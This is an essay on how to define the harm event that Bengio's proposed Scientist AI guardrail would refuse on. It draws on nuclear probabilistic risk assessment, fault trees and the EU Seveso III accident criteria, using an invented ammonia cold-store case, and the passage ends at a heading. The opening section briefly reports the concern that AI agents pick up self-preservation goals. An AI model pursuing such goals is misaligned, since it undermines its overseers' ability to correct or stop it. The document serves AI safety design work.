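# Defining the harm event an AI refuses on: lessons from nuclear, chemical and aviation risk assessment

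## What an AI that refuses by probability needs to be told

Developers commonly train AI chat systems to recognise and decline dangerous requests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a system in which one AI would instead estimate the probability that an answer leads to harm, and a separate check would withhold the answer if that probability were too high. Someone must first define what counts as harm. Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and aviation industries have written such definitions for decades, because their regulators want probabilities and a probability can only be estimated for a defined event.

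In an invented case, a cold store chills its goods with ammonia, which burns the lungs of anyone who breathes enough of it. When a gas detector in the machinery room senses ammonia, an automatic shut-off closes a valve to stop the flow. A contractor has disconnected the shut-off to carry out a repair and asks an AI whether it may stay disconnected until the work is finished. The AI has drafted an answer. Whether it should send that answer depends on what might follow, and on which of those outcomes people would call harm.

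### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called the Scientist AI as an alternative to the AI agents that large companies are building, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. They fear that an agent will pick up goals nobody gave it, including self-preservation, by imitating people or chasing reward. The Scientist AI would have no goals. Its central part is a predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. One component proposes theories that would explain the data, and another works out what those theories jointly imply, giving more weight to theories that fit the data better.

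Much of the design is meant to keep the predictor honest. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that most ordinary text enter the data only as a record that somebody made a claim. A forum post recommending short repairs without a shut-off would be evidence that someone recommended them, but would leave open whether they are safe. Bengio and colleagues also forbid rewarding the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, so that training never favours a predictor because its answers bring about a preferred outcome.

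Before the contractor sees an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the answer is released. A guardrail, separate code that people can audit, compares the estimate with a preset limit and withholds the answer if the estimate is above it. Bengio and colleagues gave this rule in 2025. In the 2026 version, the limit applies to how much releasing the answer raises the probability of harm compared with withholding it, so dangers already present in the cold store do not count against the answer.

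Most of this is still only a specification, and its central safety result is a theorem that depends on assumptions about training. The theorem concerns harms that a predictor could cause only by underestimating danger many times in a coordinated way. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the work from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes from the argument. The second exclusion covers a single wrong estimate about the cold store, so the theorem would not protect the contractor from one. The guardrail would still assess the contractor's question, and it would need a definition of harm to do so.

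### The harm event, left to the designer

That definition is the harm event, written H. It is a statement that is either true or false, and the predictor estimates its probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on guardrails, requires only that harm be something that either happens or does not. It adopts none of the mathematical theories of harm that other researchers had proposed, so that its results allow for various definitions. Among the problems still open, it lists how to turn a safety rule in plain language into a variable with a probability.

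Two years later the designer still has to supply H. Bengio and colleagues call the choice an "important and very difficult normative question that we do not resolve here". They leave it open because a definition that held up against a capable system searching for ways around it would arguably solve the alignment problem (getting AI to do what people intend) on its own. They add that H need not be perfect for their purposes, because the choice affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

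This is fair as a defence of the theorem, but it helps the contractor less, because the guardrail determines whether an answer appears. If H were badly chosen, the guardrail would block harmless answers and release harmful ones, however accurate the predictor was.

A better reply is that a predictor can cope with a vague H, because each reading of the phrase can have its own probability and the guardrail can lean towards caution. The 2025 version of the guardrail weighs the chance that an answer violates at least one plausible reading of the safety rule. This seems right for ambiguity at the edges of a definition, but it works badly as a substitute for a definition. On some plausible reading of "serious harm", nearly any practical advice about ammonia risks it, so a guardrail that applies every reading would refuse most questions about refrigeration. A guardrail that averages over the readings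 would produce a number that mixes doubt about what the gas will do with doubt about what the words mean, and nobody could later check that number against events.

Bengio and colleagues' examples of H are incomplete. One is a concentration of resources in a single actor "beyond a specified threshold", with no threshold given. Another, for a mental-health chatbot, is severe mental-health harm to N initially healthy users. They set N to 100 for a rough calculation but give no test for "severe". The examples are adequate as illustrations, but they don't settle how much harm counts or to how many people, and safety engineers have worked extensively on both questions.

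### Probabilistic risk assessment in brief

The engineers' method is probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. An analyst lists the ways a system can fail and calculates how often each one leads to a defined bad outcome. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), the best-known statement of the method, reduces a risk analysis to three questions about what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage. For the cold store, a triplet might be that a seal fails while the shut-off is disconnected, the probability of that happening, and the injury to whoever is in the room. The risk is the whole set of triplets.

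Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They wanted the full list of outcomes with their probabilities, which they drew as a curve. A guardrail that uses a yes-or-no harm event, H, has no separate measure of how severe the damage would be, so the wording of H has to include everything their third question, about consequences, would have covered.

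A table from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by rail shows how much wording it takes to define a harm event. It lists the probability that N or more people will receive a radiation dose of D or more. A note under the table specifies that this is a dose to the whole body from fission products that are released by an accident during this one shipment and then settle on the ground. With that definition, even someone who disputes the probabilities knows what they refer to. The probability that at least one person receives the smallest dose listed or more is about 1.2 in 100,000. The probability that ten or more people receive the largest dose listed or more is about 1 in 2.4 million.

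To get such a probability, analysts often draw a fault tree. Roberts, Vesely and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, wrote up the technique for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, out of a course that more than 200 of its staff and contractors had attended. The analyst puts the undesired event, called the top event, at the head of the tree and works down through the simpler failures that would produce it. Gates join the failures. An AND gate needs everything beneath it to happen, and an OR gate needs only one thing. A small tree for the cold store, in words:

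- Top event: ammonia fills the machinery room. AND gate, so both of these must happen:
  - Ammonia leaks from the pipework.
  - Nothing stops the flow. OR gate, so any one of these is enough:
    - The detector fails to sense the gas.
    - The valve sticks open.
    - The shut-off is out of action.

The contractor's question concerns the last line. While the shut-off is disconnected, the OR gate is already satisfied, so a pipe leak alone would cause the top event. The tree also depends on which top event is chosen. If it were "a neighbour breathes ammonia", the analyst would need further branches for doors, ventilation and wind. The top event has to be defined before anyone can start drawing the tree, and H plays the same role in the guardrail.

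An event tree runs the other way, forward from an initiating event. If a pipe leaks, the tree branches on whether the detector senses it, whether the valve closes and whether the contractor gets out. Each path finishes in an end state, which may or may not be the one people fear. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, draws trees in both directions and advises analysts to begin by clearly describing the "as-planned" scenario. For the contractor, that means the repair ends and the shut-off goes back into service without a leak.

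The numbers on these trees can be frequencies or probabilities, as Kaplan and Garrick use the terms. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as the share of repairs with a disconnected shut-off that end with gas in the room. A probability is a degree of confidence, and they define its scale with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, the probability that a blind draw will give 632 or less is 0.632. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident in that result as in drawing one of those coupons.

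A predictor's output is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, meaning that it is relative to what the data support. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Likewise, a predictor given only the contractor's typed question has no information about a seal that began to leak that morning.

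Frequency still matters to whoever checks the system. Any one repair is a single event, but many sites will ask much the same question, so there is a true rate of harm to find. Kaplan recommends using a probability curve over the unknown frequency in such cases, and he thought it the most useful format he knew.

Risk analysts argued at length over this vocabulary. The Society for Risk Analysis once appointed a committee to define "risk", and Kaplan recalls that it worked for four years, gave up, and asked each author to choose a meaning and explain it clearly. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an early American PRA, objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in what the analysts missed. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed an extra category, with its own probability, for everything not yet thought of. They also noted that the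 alternatives to building reactors have unlisted risks too. The extra category is a partial answer at best, because there is little evidence from which to estimate its probability. Defining the event by its outcome helps somewhat with unlisted accidents, because if ammonia injures the contractor by a route that nobody listed, the event has still happened and an auditor can still count it.

PRA is worth trying as a model for H because people have calculated with its definitions, contested them in public and revised them. Those definitions may not fit an AI's refusals, so the fit needs testing at each step. A reactor is one installation with a known set of parts, whereas an AI that answers questions has to deal with whatever people type.

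### What "serious harm" leaves open

A designer in a hurry might fill in H for the cold store as "the answer causes serious harm". Most people would accept the phrase in conversation. It is no use for a calculation, because it leaves these things unsettled:

- Which harm? Escaping ammonia can injure people, spoil the stored food and poison a stream. Losing a warehouse of food is serious to its owner, and the phrase does not exclude it.
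- How much? Paté-Cornell (2025) observes that qualitative assessments end in adjectives such as "small", and "serious" is another of these. Somewhere between an hour of coughing and a death there has to be a line.
- To whom? The contractor chose to ask and to act on the answer. A colleague in the next room chose neither, and the same goes for a family living beyond the fence. The phrase also leaves out how many people it takes.
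- From what cause? The shut-off was already disconnected when the contractor asked. If a pipe then bursts, the answer may have caused the injury or merely preceded it. The contractor may have misread sound advice, or somebody may have wanted the gas to escape.
- Who decides that it happened? The contractor might go home with sore lungs and tell nobody, and the site's accident book would stay empty. Bengio and colleagues treated this as a technical problem in 2024. One theory holds that H is true when harm has occurred, and a rival theory that H is true when someone has recorded harm. For as long as the records are right, both theories fit the data equally well, and no amount of that data can show which of them the predictor ought to use.

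## Choosing a point between cause and harm, as nuclear analysts do

A chain of events connects the contractor's question to a possible injury, and a designer could place H at any link. Nuclear analysts face the same choice. Radiation from a reactor can kill people, but in most nuclear PRAs, analysts stop well short of deaths and calculate how often a reactor would overheat and damage its own fuel. They call that state core damage and use it as a surrogate event, meaning an earlier event that is easier to measure and stands in for the harm.

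Nuclear analysts took a while to settle on a point between cause and harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) history of its numerical targets, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), goes back to 1967, when F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging accidents by their frequency and by how much radioactive iodine they released. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident, defined as a dose above 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, proposed the same probability for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The event had become far worse, but someone comparing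 only the probabilities would have seen no change.

### Three levels of calculation

Analysts divide a full nuclear PRA into three levels, and each level adds its own doubts to those it inherits.

A Level 1 analysis starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of outside power, and follows the equipment failures and human errors that could come next, up to the point where core damage begins. Many of the inputs are failure rates for pumps, valves and generators, whose failures are recorded, but the result is still rough. Callan (1997), in *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, wrote as the NRC's senior staff official that the models could hardly resolve differences smaller than one in a million per reactor-year. Minor choices in the arithmetic could change the result by more than that.

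Level 2 begins at the onset of core damage. The analyst works out how the core melts and whether the containment, the steel or concrete building around the reactor, keeps the radioactive material in. The containment might fail, or the material might bypass it, for instance through a ruptured steam generator tube. Few cores have ever melted, so there is little evidence. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the NRC listed the progress of a melting core, the movement of radioactive material and the strain on the containment among the uncertainties that came from lack of experience.

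In Level 3, the analyst estimates how the release affects people, which means modelling the weather, how quickly the neighbours leave, what dose they receive and how many die of it. In 2000 the NRC's staff considered adding a goal for contaminated land and advised against it, partly because the tools for estimating contamination and dose far from a plant were weak.

An estimate of core damage avoids the uncertainties that Levels 2 and 3 add to an estimate of deaths. It also describes only the plant. Two identical reactors, one in a desert and one beside a city, could have the same frequency of core damage but very different expected deaths. That suited a regulator who wanted to judge the reactor separately from its surroundings.

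### What counts as core damage

The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines core damage loosely, as damage that "could" lead to a release that "could" affect public health. An auditor would struggle to test either possibility.

The glossary also quotes a tighter definition from the standard that two engineering societies, ASME and ANS, wrote for PRAs. The standard defines core damage as "uncovery and heatup of the reactor core" to the point where analysts anticipate "prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage". Uncovery means that the cooling water no longer covers the fuel, and oxidation is the hot metal around the fuel reacting with steam. The damage must also involve enough of the core that a release would harm the health of people off the site.

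Much of this definition is useful to someone writing H. It begins with a physical process that instruments can track, and it sets the event at the moment when severe damage is expected, so nobody has to wait for the fuel to melt. Its last condition ties the event to public harm through the amount of material involved, without requiring any of it to escape. The definition therefore includes a badly damaged core inside an intact containment but excludes a small patch of damaged fuel.

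Engineers can still disagree about what counts as "anticipated," so they often add a number. In analyses that follow one assumed accident without giving it a probability, they commonly define core damage as starting when the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, reaches a peak temperature of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Engineers may disagree about a simulation, but those who accept the same one must agree on whether the accident counts as core damage. The temperature is a surrogate for fuel damage, which is itself a surrogate for harm to the public.

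People often confuse core damage with core melt, which comes later, but the choice between them affects how strict a safety target is. In 1983 the NRC wanted a large-scale core melt to be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In 1990 it endorsed the same figure as a benchmark for core damage. Read literally, this made the target stricter, because some accidents damage a core without melting it on a large scale.

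Core damage can also happen without much harm to anyone outside the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a large part of the core melted, but the containment held nearly all of the radioactive material. A PRA that ended at core damage would count that accident as a full failure.

### The arithmetic back to deaths

If core damage isn't the harm, analysts have to show that limiting it also limits the harm. The argument starts from the NRC's 1986 policy statement, which set health goals under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to each of two risks its neighbours already ran. These are the risk of sudden death in all other accidents, for people within a mile of the site, and the risk of death from cancer of any other cause, for people within ten miles. Analysts use figures of 5 in 10 million a year for early death and 2 in a million a year for cancer death, which imply background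 risks of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 a year.

The surrogates have their own numbers. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) uses a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as the stand-in for the cancer goal. For early death it uses a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000. A large early release is one that leaves the containment before the people nearby have got away. The step from surrogate to goal is one multiplication:

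*yearly risk to an average neighbour = frequency of the event × chance that the event kills that neighbour*

Dividing each goal by the frequency of its surrogate gives the highest chance of death per event at which meeting the surrogate still means meeting the goal.

| Surrogate | Frequency per reactor-year | Health goal per year | Highest tolerable chance of death per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10 million (early death) | 1 in 20 |
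| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million (cancer) | 1 in 50 |

So the large early release figure protects the neighbours only if such a release would kill, on average, no more than one in twenty of the people within a mile. The NRC's staff judged from existing PRAs that 1 in 100,000 was low enough to meet the goal without being needlessly strict. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, describes both surrogate figures as leaving some margin. The staff's judgement is an empirical one about the reactors they had studied. It could be wrong for a plant where evacuation is slow, and would have to be made again for another kind of plant.

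The NRC treats these figures as guidelines, and its 2018 guide describes the boundaries as indicative. Industry commenters complained in 1997 that the core damage figure was much more restrictive than the health goals it served. That would be a fair objection if the health goals were the only reason for the figure, but the NRC also wanted to prevent core damage for its own sake. In its 1986 statement, it had warned that a severe accident would erode public confidence and unsettle the industry even if nobody died. The NRC also wanted to balance preventing accidents with containing them. Its advisory committee worried about a plant with "great core protection but marginal containment performance". The large early release figure addresses that weakness, which a limit on core damage alone would miss.

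Some harms fall outside both surrogates because the 1986 goals concern only life and health. The staff acknowledged in 1997 that, as Chernobyl had shown, contaminated land could be a major part of an accident's cost to society, and the question came up again after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2013 the Commission decided against a new policy and settled for better guidance on counting costs. Refining the definition of core damage could not have made up for the goals' omission of contaminated land. Likewise, a designer who leaves spoiled food or a poisoned stream out of the harm behind H should not count on a surrogate to cover them.

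### The large release that nobody could define

The 1986 statement also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It did not define "large," and the NRC's staff spent several years trying to do so.

In 1989 the staff proposed defining a large release as "a release that has a potential for causing an offsite early fatality". The Commission objected that this depended on who lived near the plant, and asked for a definition based on the release alone. Taylor (1990), in *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale*, presented two alternatives to the Commission on the staff's behalf. The one he recommended would count a release as large if it reached an amount, still to be determined, that could cause one or more prompt deaths at a representative site. The Commission agreed, and the staff began working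 out the amount.

The staff gave up trying to define a large release in 1993. They had found that any definition, combined with the Commission's frequency of one in a million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The Commission had known that its frequency was stricter than the goals, but thought the gap was within a factor of ten.

The multiplication above helps to explain this. Suppose that 1,000 people live within a mile and that a release just big enough to count as large kills one of them, so the average neighbour's chance of dying in it is 1 in 1,000. If such a release happens once in a million years, the yearly risk is 1 in a billion, which is 500 times below the goal for early death. Even a release that killed half the neighbours would only just bring the risk up to the goal at that frequency. The staff had the frequency limit before they had defined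 a large release, and no release they could reasonably call large would fit that limit.

The advisory committee supported stopping. It argued that a definition of a large release would either replace the health goals or, if it agreed with them, be redundant. The redundancy argument seems too quick, because a surrogate that agrees with the goals is still useful if it is easier to calculate. But the committee thought the NRC already had easier measures. It pointed to a core damage frequency of at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a chance of at most 1 in 10 that the containment then fails. Multiplied together, these limits allow core damage followed by containment failure once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the abandoned guideline allowed for large releases.

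The committee had also written a list of what a good surrogate should do, and it holds up well outside nuclear engineering. A surrogate should:

- agree with the goal above it;
- be simpler than that goal;
- not be so strict that it amounts to a new policy;
- apply widely;
- make sense to the public;
- fit the way analysts already work.

The large release failed on strictness.

Some other regulators define a large release by its amount. Canada's, for example, counts a release as large if it contains more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived contaminant. An investigator can estimate that amount from air and soil samples without deciding whether anyone might have died. But caesium is a better indicator of how long land stays contaminated than of early deaths, so the threshold needs separate justification as a measure of harm to health.

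The American version returned as the "large early release", which EPRI defined in 1995 by the state of the containment. One form was an unfiltered opening, large enough to empty the building of its contents within an hour, that occurred no later than four hours after the reactor vessel broke. The NRC staff's 1997 version was a "significant unmitigated release" before "effective evacuation" with a potential for prompt health effects. An auditor could check EPRI's version with a clock and a measurement of the hole. The staff's version is closer to the harm, but the auditor would first have to decide what "significant" and "effective" mean, a problem the staff had failed to solve in 1993.

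### When the plant no longer matches the surrogate

Using core damage as a surrogate for harm depends on assumptions about which barriers are in place, and ordinary maintenance can make those assumptions false. When a reactor is shut down, workers may open the containment. Callan pointed out that core damage and large early release are then essentially the same event, since nothing stands between the damaged fuel and the outside air. The material in a shut-down core is also less likely to cause early deaths, which is another reason the usual definition of a large early release fits badly. The 2018 guide calls the large early release guideline impractical in some of these states and suggests that operators may instead use a stricter core damage figure, such as 1 in 100,000.

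The standard definition of core damage doesn't fit some new reactors because it assumes solid fuel under water. These designs dissolve their fuel in molten salt, so the fuel is normally liquid and there is no solid core to uncover. The NRC anticipated something like this in 1990, when it accepted that different classes of reactor might need different subsidiary targets.

For reactors not cooled by ordinary water, analysts can now calculate the dose without first estimating core damage. In a method that the NRC endorsed in 2020, they group similar accident sequences and plot each group's expected frequency against the dose a person at the plant's boundary would receive over 30 days. The chart has a reference line, which includes the point 750 rem at 5 in 10 million per plant-year, but the NRC's staff cautioned that the line is not a regulatory limit. Analysts then add up the risk from all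 the groups and compare it directly with the two health goals.

Dose works for any reactor, but estimating it requires the release and weather calculations that core damage had let analysts avoid. The NRC faced this trade-off when drafting Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, recounts that the NRC's staff wanted applicants to prove that they met the health goals, which in effect meant a detailed PRA for every design. The Commissioners rejected that. The version then proposed would let each applicant propose and justify its own overall measure of risk, which might be the health goals, core damage or something new. White's organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had lobbied for more flexible rules. Flexibility helps designers of unusual reactors, but it also means that two applicants could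 report the same probability for different events, as the proposals of 1973 and 1976 did.

### A ladder for the cold store

The same chain for the cold store has six steps, from the AI's answer to the injury. The table describes each step by how easily an auditor could observe it, how much it depends on the AI's answer, and how strongly it implies harm.

| Rung | Can an auditor observe it? | How much does the answer control it? | Does it imply harm? |
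|---|---|---|---|
| Answer released | Yes, the system can log it | Completely | Barely, since most such answers will hurt nobody |
| Shut-off left disconnected | Yes, if someone inspects the site or keeps a record | A good deal, though the contractor may ignore the advice | Weakly, because a leak must also happen |
| Leak | Often, but small leaks can go unnoticed | Hardly at all, since seals fail for their own reasons | Weakly if the shut-off works, much more if it does not |
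| Large release | Yes, the plant loses a quantity of ammonia that someone can measure | Partly, because the answer affects whether anything stops the leak | Fairly firmly if anyone is nearby |
| Exposure | Poorly, since few people measure what they breathe | Partly, as the answer might tell the contractor to wear a respirator | Firmly at a high enough dose |
| Injury | Only if the person reports it or sees a doctor | Least, because it also depends on escape, health and treatment | Completely |

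An answer can affect a later event on the ladder more than an earlier one. Advice to leave the shut-off disconnected has little effect on whether a pipe leaks, but it affects whether a leak turns into a large release. If H were "a pipe leaks during the repair", the guardrail would estimate almost the same probability of H whether it released or withheld the answer, and the difference would never reach a limit set on it.

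The top of the ladder doesn't work well either. If H were "the shut-off stays disconnected", the guardrail would refuse any answer that allowed it, including sound advice for a site with good ventilation and somebody watching a portable gas meter. That would in effect ban a working practice, much as the large release guideline would have become a new safety policy. A refusal might not get the shut-off reconnected, because the contractor had disconnected it before asking.

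A predictor can output a probability of injury as easily as a probability of a leak, but the injury prediction is harder to trust and check. Nuclear analysts have the same problem when they calculate deaths. If every one of the roughly one hundred American power reactors just met the core damage guideline, the country would expect about one such accident a century. The same calculation for large early releases gives one in a thousand years. Cold stores are more numerous than reactors and an AI may answer thousands of similar questions, so records of leaks could build up much faster. Injuries would be rarer than leaks and less reliably reported.

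A large release of ammonia into the machinery room looks like the best place for H. It leaves physical evidence, the answer has some influence over it, and it is dangerous to anyone present. It also comes after the part of the chain that involves the AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn that a modern AI system can't be divided into components with known failure rates, and compare modelling one to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. That difficulty affects the start of the chain, where an answer changes what a contractor does. The steps from a large release to an injury involve gas, doors and lungs, and they stay the same when a developer updates the model. If H were earlier, at the disconnected shut-off, a change in how much contractors trust the AI could make the predictor's estimates worse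 without anyone noticing until much later.

The link from release to injury still has to be justified separately. Suppose a designer will accept a 1 in a million chance of injury from an answer and believes that one large release in ten injures somebody. The matching limit for a large release is 1 in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but the one-in-ten estimate could realistically fail if it came from machinery rooms that are usually empty. During a repair, the contractor is in the room. If half of large releases then injure somebody, the limit allows a 1 in 200,000 chance of injury, five times what the designer meant to accept.

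In this state, the cold store is like a reactor with its containment open. The disconnected shut-off has removed the barrier between a leak and a large release, and the repair has put a person beside the pipework. A limit worked out for normal running would be wrong in the situation that prompted the question. The designer could use a separate limit for occupied rooms, or make a person's presence part of H. Either would make the definition longer, and questions about other subjects, such as medicines or scaffolding, would need their own surrogates.

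The word "large" also still needs a numerical value. The NRC's staff ran into trouble partly because they had set the frequency before the quantity. For ammonia, a designer can start with the quantity, and European chemical law already has numerical criteria for which accidents a site must report.

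## Replacing adjectives with numbers, as EU chemical law does

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) regulates sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Most people call it Seveso III, after an Italian town that a chemical release contaminated in 1976. The directive defines a major accident twice. Article 3 describes one in general terms, and Annex VI gives notification criteria, the mostly numerical tests for whether a country must report an accident to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

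### The broad clause and the duties that rest on it

Under Article 3, a major accident is an occurrence "such as a major emission, fire, or explosion" that results from uncontrolled developments at a site, involves at least one dangerous substance, and leads to "serious danger to human health or the environment". The danger may be immediate or delayed, on the site or beyond it. The definition depends on the adjectives "serious" and "major", and "major" is itself part of the term being defined.

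Most of the operator's duties depend on this clause. An operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and must be able to prove it to inspectors at any time. Operators of the larger sites also write a safety report showing that they have identified the major accidents that could happen there. If an operator's precautions are seriously deficient, the authorities must stop the site from operating.

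Broad wording suits these duties. If they covered only accidents that reached set numbers, an operator could foresee an accident that would put five workers in hospital and ignore it, because the threshold in Annex VI is six. The word "danger" also covers a gas escape that hurt nobody only because the wind was blowing the other way. With broad wording, though, officials in two countries could disagree about whether identical accidents were major. This does little damage to prevention, since a careful operator will prepare for such accidents either way. But it would make a shared record of accidents nearly useless, and the notification criteria exist to build one.

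### The criteria in Annex VI

An EU country must tell the Commission within a year about any major accident that meets at least one of the criteria in Annex VI.

| Consequence | The accident is notifiable if |
|---|---|
| Fire, explosion or accidental discharge | it involves at least 5 percent of the "upper-tier" quantity for the substance |
| Death or injury | one person dies, or six injured people on the site spend at least 24 hours in hospital, or one person from outside the site does |
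| Homes | it leaves a dwelling outside the site damaged and unusable |
| Evacuation, or confinement indoors | this lasts more than 2 hours, and people × hours comes to at least 500 |
| Loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone | this lasts more than 2 hours, and people × hours comes to at least 1,000 |
| Land | it does permanent or long-term damage to 0.5 hectares of protected habitat or 10 hectares of more widespread habitat, including farmland |
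| Fresh water and sea | it does significant or long-term damage to 10 km of river or canal, 1 hectare of lake or pond, 2 hectares of delta, or 2 hectares of coastline or open sea |
| Groundwater | it does significant damage to 1 hectare |
| Property | the damage reaches €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it |
| Other countries | it directly involves a dangerous substance and has effects across a border |

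Officials still have to decide what counts as "significant" damage to a lake, and the criterion on effects in other countries has no number. But most of the criteria can be checked with just a clock, a map or a hospital register. For example, the criterion on people kept indoors multiplies the number of people by the hours. An accident that keeps 200 people indoors for three hours scores 600 and is notifiable, while one that keeps 100 people indoors for four hours scores 400 and is not notifiable on that criterion.

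The upper-tier quantity comes from Annex I, which sets two quantities for each substance. A site with 50 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia (ammonia without water, used in refrigeration plants) comes under the directive, and a site with 200 tonnes moves into the upper tier, which has stricter duties. Five percent of 200 tonnes is 10 tonnes, so an accidental discharge of 10 tonnes is notifiable even if nobody is hurt. The same 10-tonne threshold applies to a site that holds only 60 tonnes.

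The broad clause still applies first because the criteria cover only major accidents, so someone must already have judged that the 10 tonnes led to serious danger. Few people would dispute that about 10 tonnes of ammonia, but in law the numbers narrow the adjective "serious" without replacing it.

Using a percentage saved the lawmakers from choosing a new figure for every chemical. The same 5 percent gives 1,250 tonnes for petrol, 1.25 tonnes for chlorine, 7.5 kilograms for methyl isocyanate (the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984) and 50 grams for the most toxic dioxins. These amounts differ because the Annex I quantities were already set according to how dangerous each substance was judged to be.

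A designer who copied the 10 tonnes into H for the cold store would make a serious mistake. If the store holds three tonnes, it can't lose ten, so the predictor would correctly put the probability of H at zero and the guardrail would release any answer, even though a few kilograms of ammonia in a closed machinery room could kill the contractor. The EU chose its figure to identify accidents that officials across Europe should study, and relied on other criteria to cover a death from a small leak.

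### Why one criterion is enough

A country must report an accident that meets any one of the criteria, such as killing someone, wrecking a home, polluting a river or causing damage across a border. If lawmakers had joined the criteria with "and", a country would have to report only accidents that met all of them.

The Seveso release shows why it matters to have several criteria. In July 1976 a reactor at a chemical plant overheated and vented a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died that day, but over the following weeks animals died and children developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. The authorities began evacuating people about two weeks after the release, and doctors monitored the exposed residents for cancer for decades. The release would not have met the criterion for deaths, and it would have met the evacuation criterion only after about two weeks. The quantity criterion fits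 best, because estimates of the dioxin released vary widely but are well above the 50-gram threshold. Even so, officials could have applied it only once they knew the cloud contained dioxin, which took more than a week.

The Seveso release also helps explain why the clause is so broad. The words "immediate or delayed" and "inside or outside" closely match what happened there, and "danger" covers the period when people had inhaled the dioxin but were not yet ill.

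For a predictor, "or" has a convenient arithmetic. Suppose that during the contractor's repair the probability of a large release is 1 in 1,000 and the probability of a death from ammonia is 1 in 5,000, and that four in five of those deaths would happen in a large release. The probability that at least one of the two happens is:

*0.001 + 0.0002 − 0.00016 = 0.00104*

The last term removes the cases that the sum would otherwise count twice. Adding the death criterion raises the estimate by only 4 percent, and H now covers a death from a leak too small to count as large. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever the criteria describe much the same accidents. If a designer adds criteria for unrelated harms, such as spoiled food, the estimate can grow much more, and the guardrail will refuse more often. An extra criterion in an AI's guardrail can leave another contractor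 without an answer, whereas in EU law it only adds a report for an official to file.

Under the last clause of Annex VI, countries should also notify accidents or "near misses" that meet none of the numerical criteria but that they regard as being "of particular technical interest" for preventing major accidents or limiting their consequences. Suppose that a valve at a cold store jams, 300 kilograms of ammonia escape, and a passing technician closes the line by hand. The leak meets none of the criteria, but engineers at similar plants would want to know about the valve. The clause gets such events recorded without lowering the thresholds. Its weakness is that each country decides what is interesting, and the clause uses "should" where the numerical part uses "must". An AI developer could use a similar clause to collect and learn from cases in which an answer nearly contributed to an accident,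 without counting them as H.

### Thirty years of nearly the same words

The broad clause has barely changed since the first Seveso directive in 1982. That version already covered serious danger, immediate or delayed, but tied it to an "industrial activity" and referred to danger to "man". The European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996) tied it to the operation of an establishment and referred to "human health and/or the environment". In 2012, "and/or" became "or".

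The EU introduced the numerical criteria in 1996. The 2012 list is almost identical and keeps the threshold of 2 million for property damage, which the 1996 directive gave in ECU, the euro's predecessor. Prices have risen since 1996, so the same 2 million now covers smaller accidents, although nobody decided to make the criterion stricter. Fixed numbers therefore need periodic review.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) would have cut the quantity criterion from 5 percent to 1 percent, so that officials could learn sooner from accidents and near misses involving large quantities. The threshold for reporting an ammonia discharge would have fallen from 10 tonnes to two. The adopted text kept 5 percent. The choice of threshold depends on how many reports officials want to read and how much they expect to learn from them,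 not on any property of ammonia.

Ammonia had been on the Seveso list only through its hazard category, so the EU's new system for classifying chemicals could have changed its thresholds. The Commission also proposed listing ammonia by name to keep them the same. AI designers who define H using a category from somebody else's scheme, such as a medical scale or a list of controlled substances, run the same risk that H will change when the scheme does.

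The numbers in Annex VI are also easier to change than the broad clause in Article 3. The Commission may adapt the annex to technical progress without a new directive, as long as it does not substantially change anyone's obligations. Article 3 is outside that power, so changing it takes full legislation. This seems a sensible division for an AI developer to copy. Changing the broad clause would need wide agreement, while engineers could revise the numbers under a published version history.

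### Rewriting a harm event for an AI

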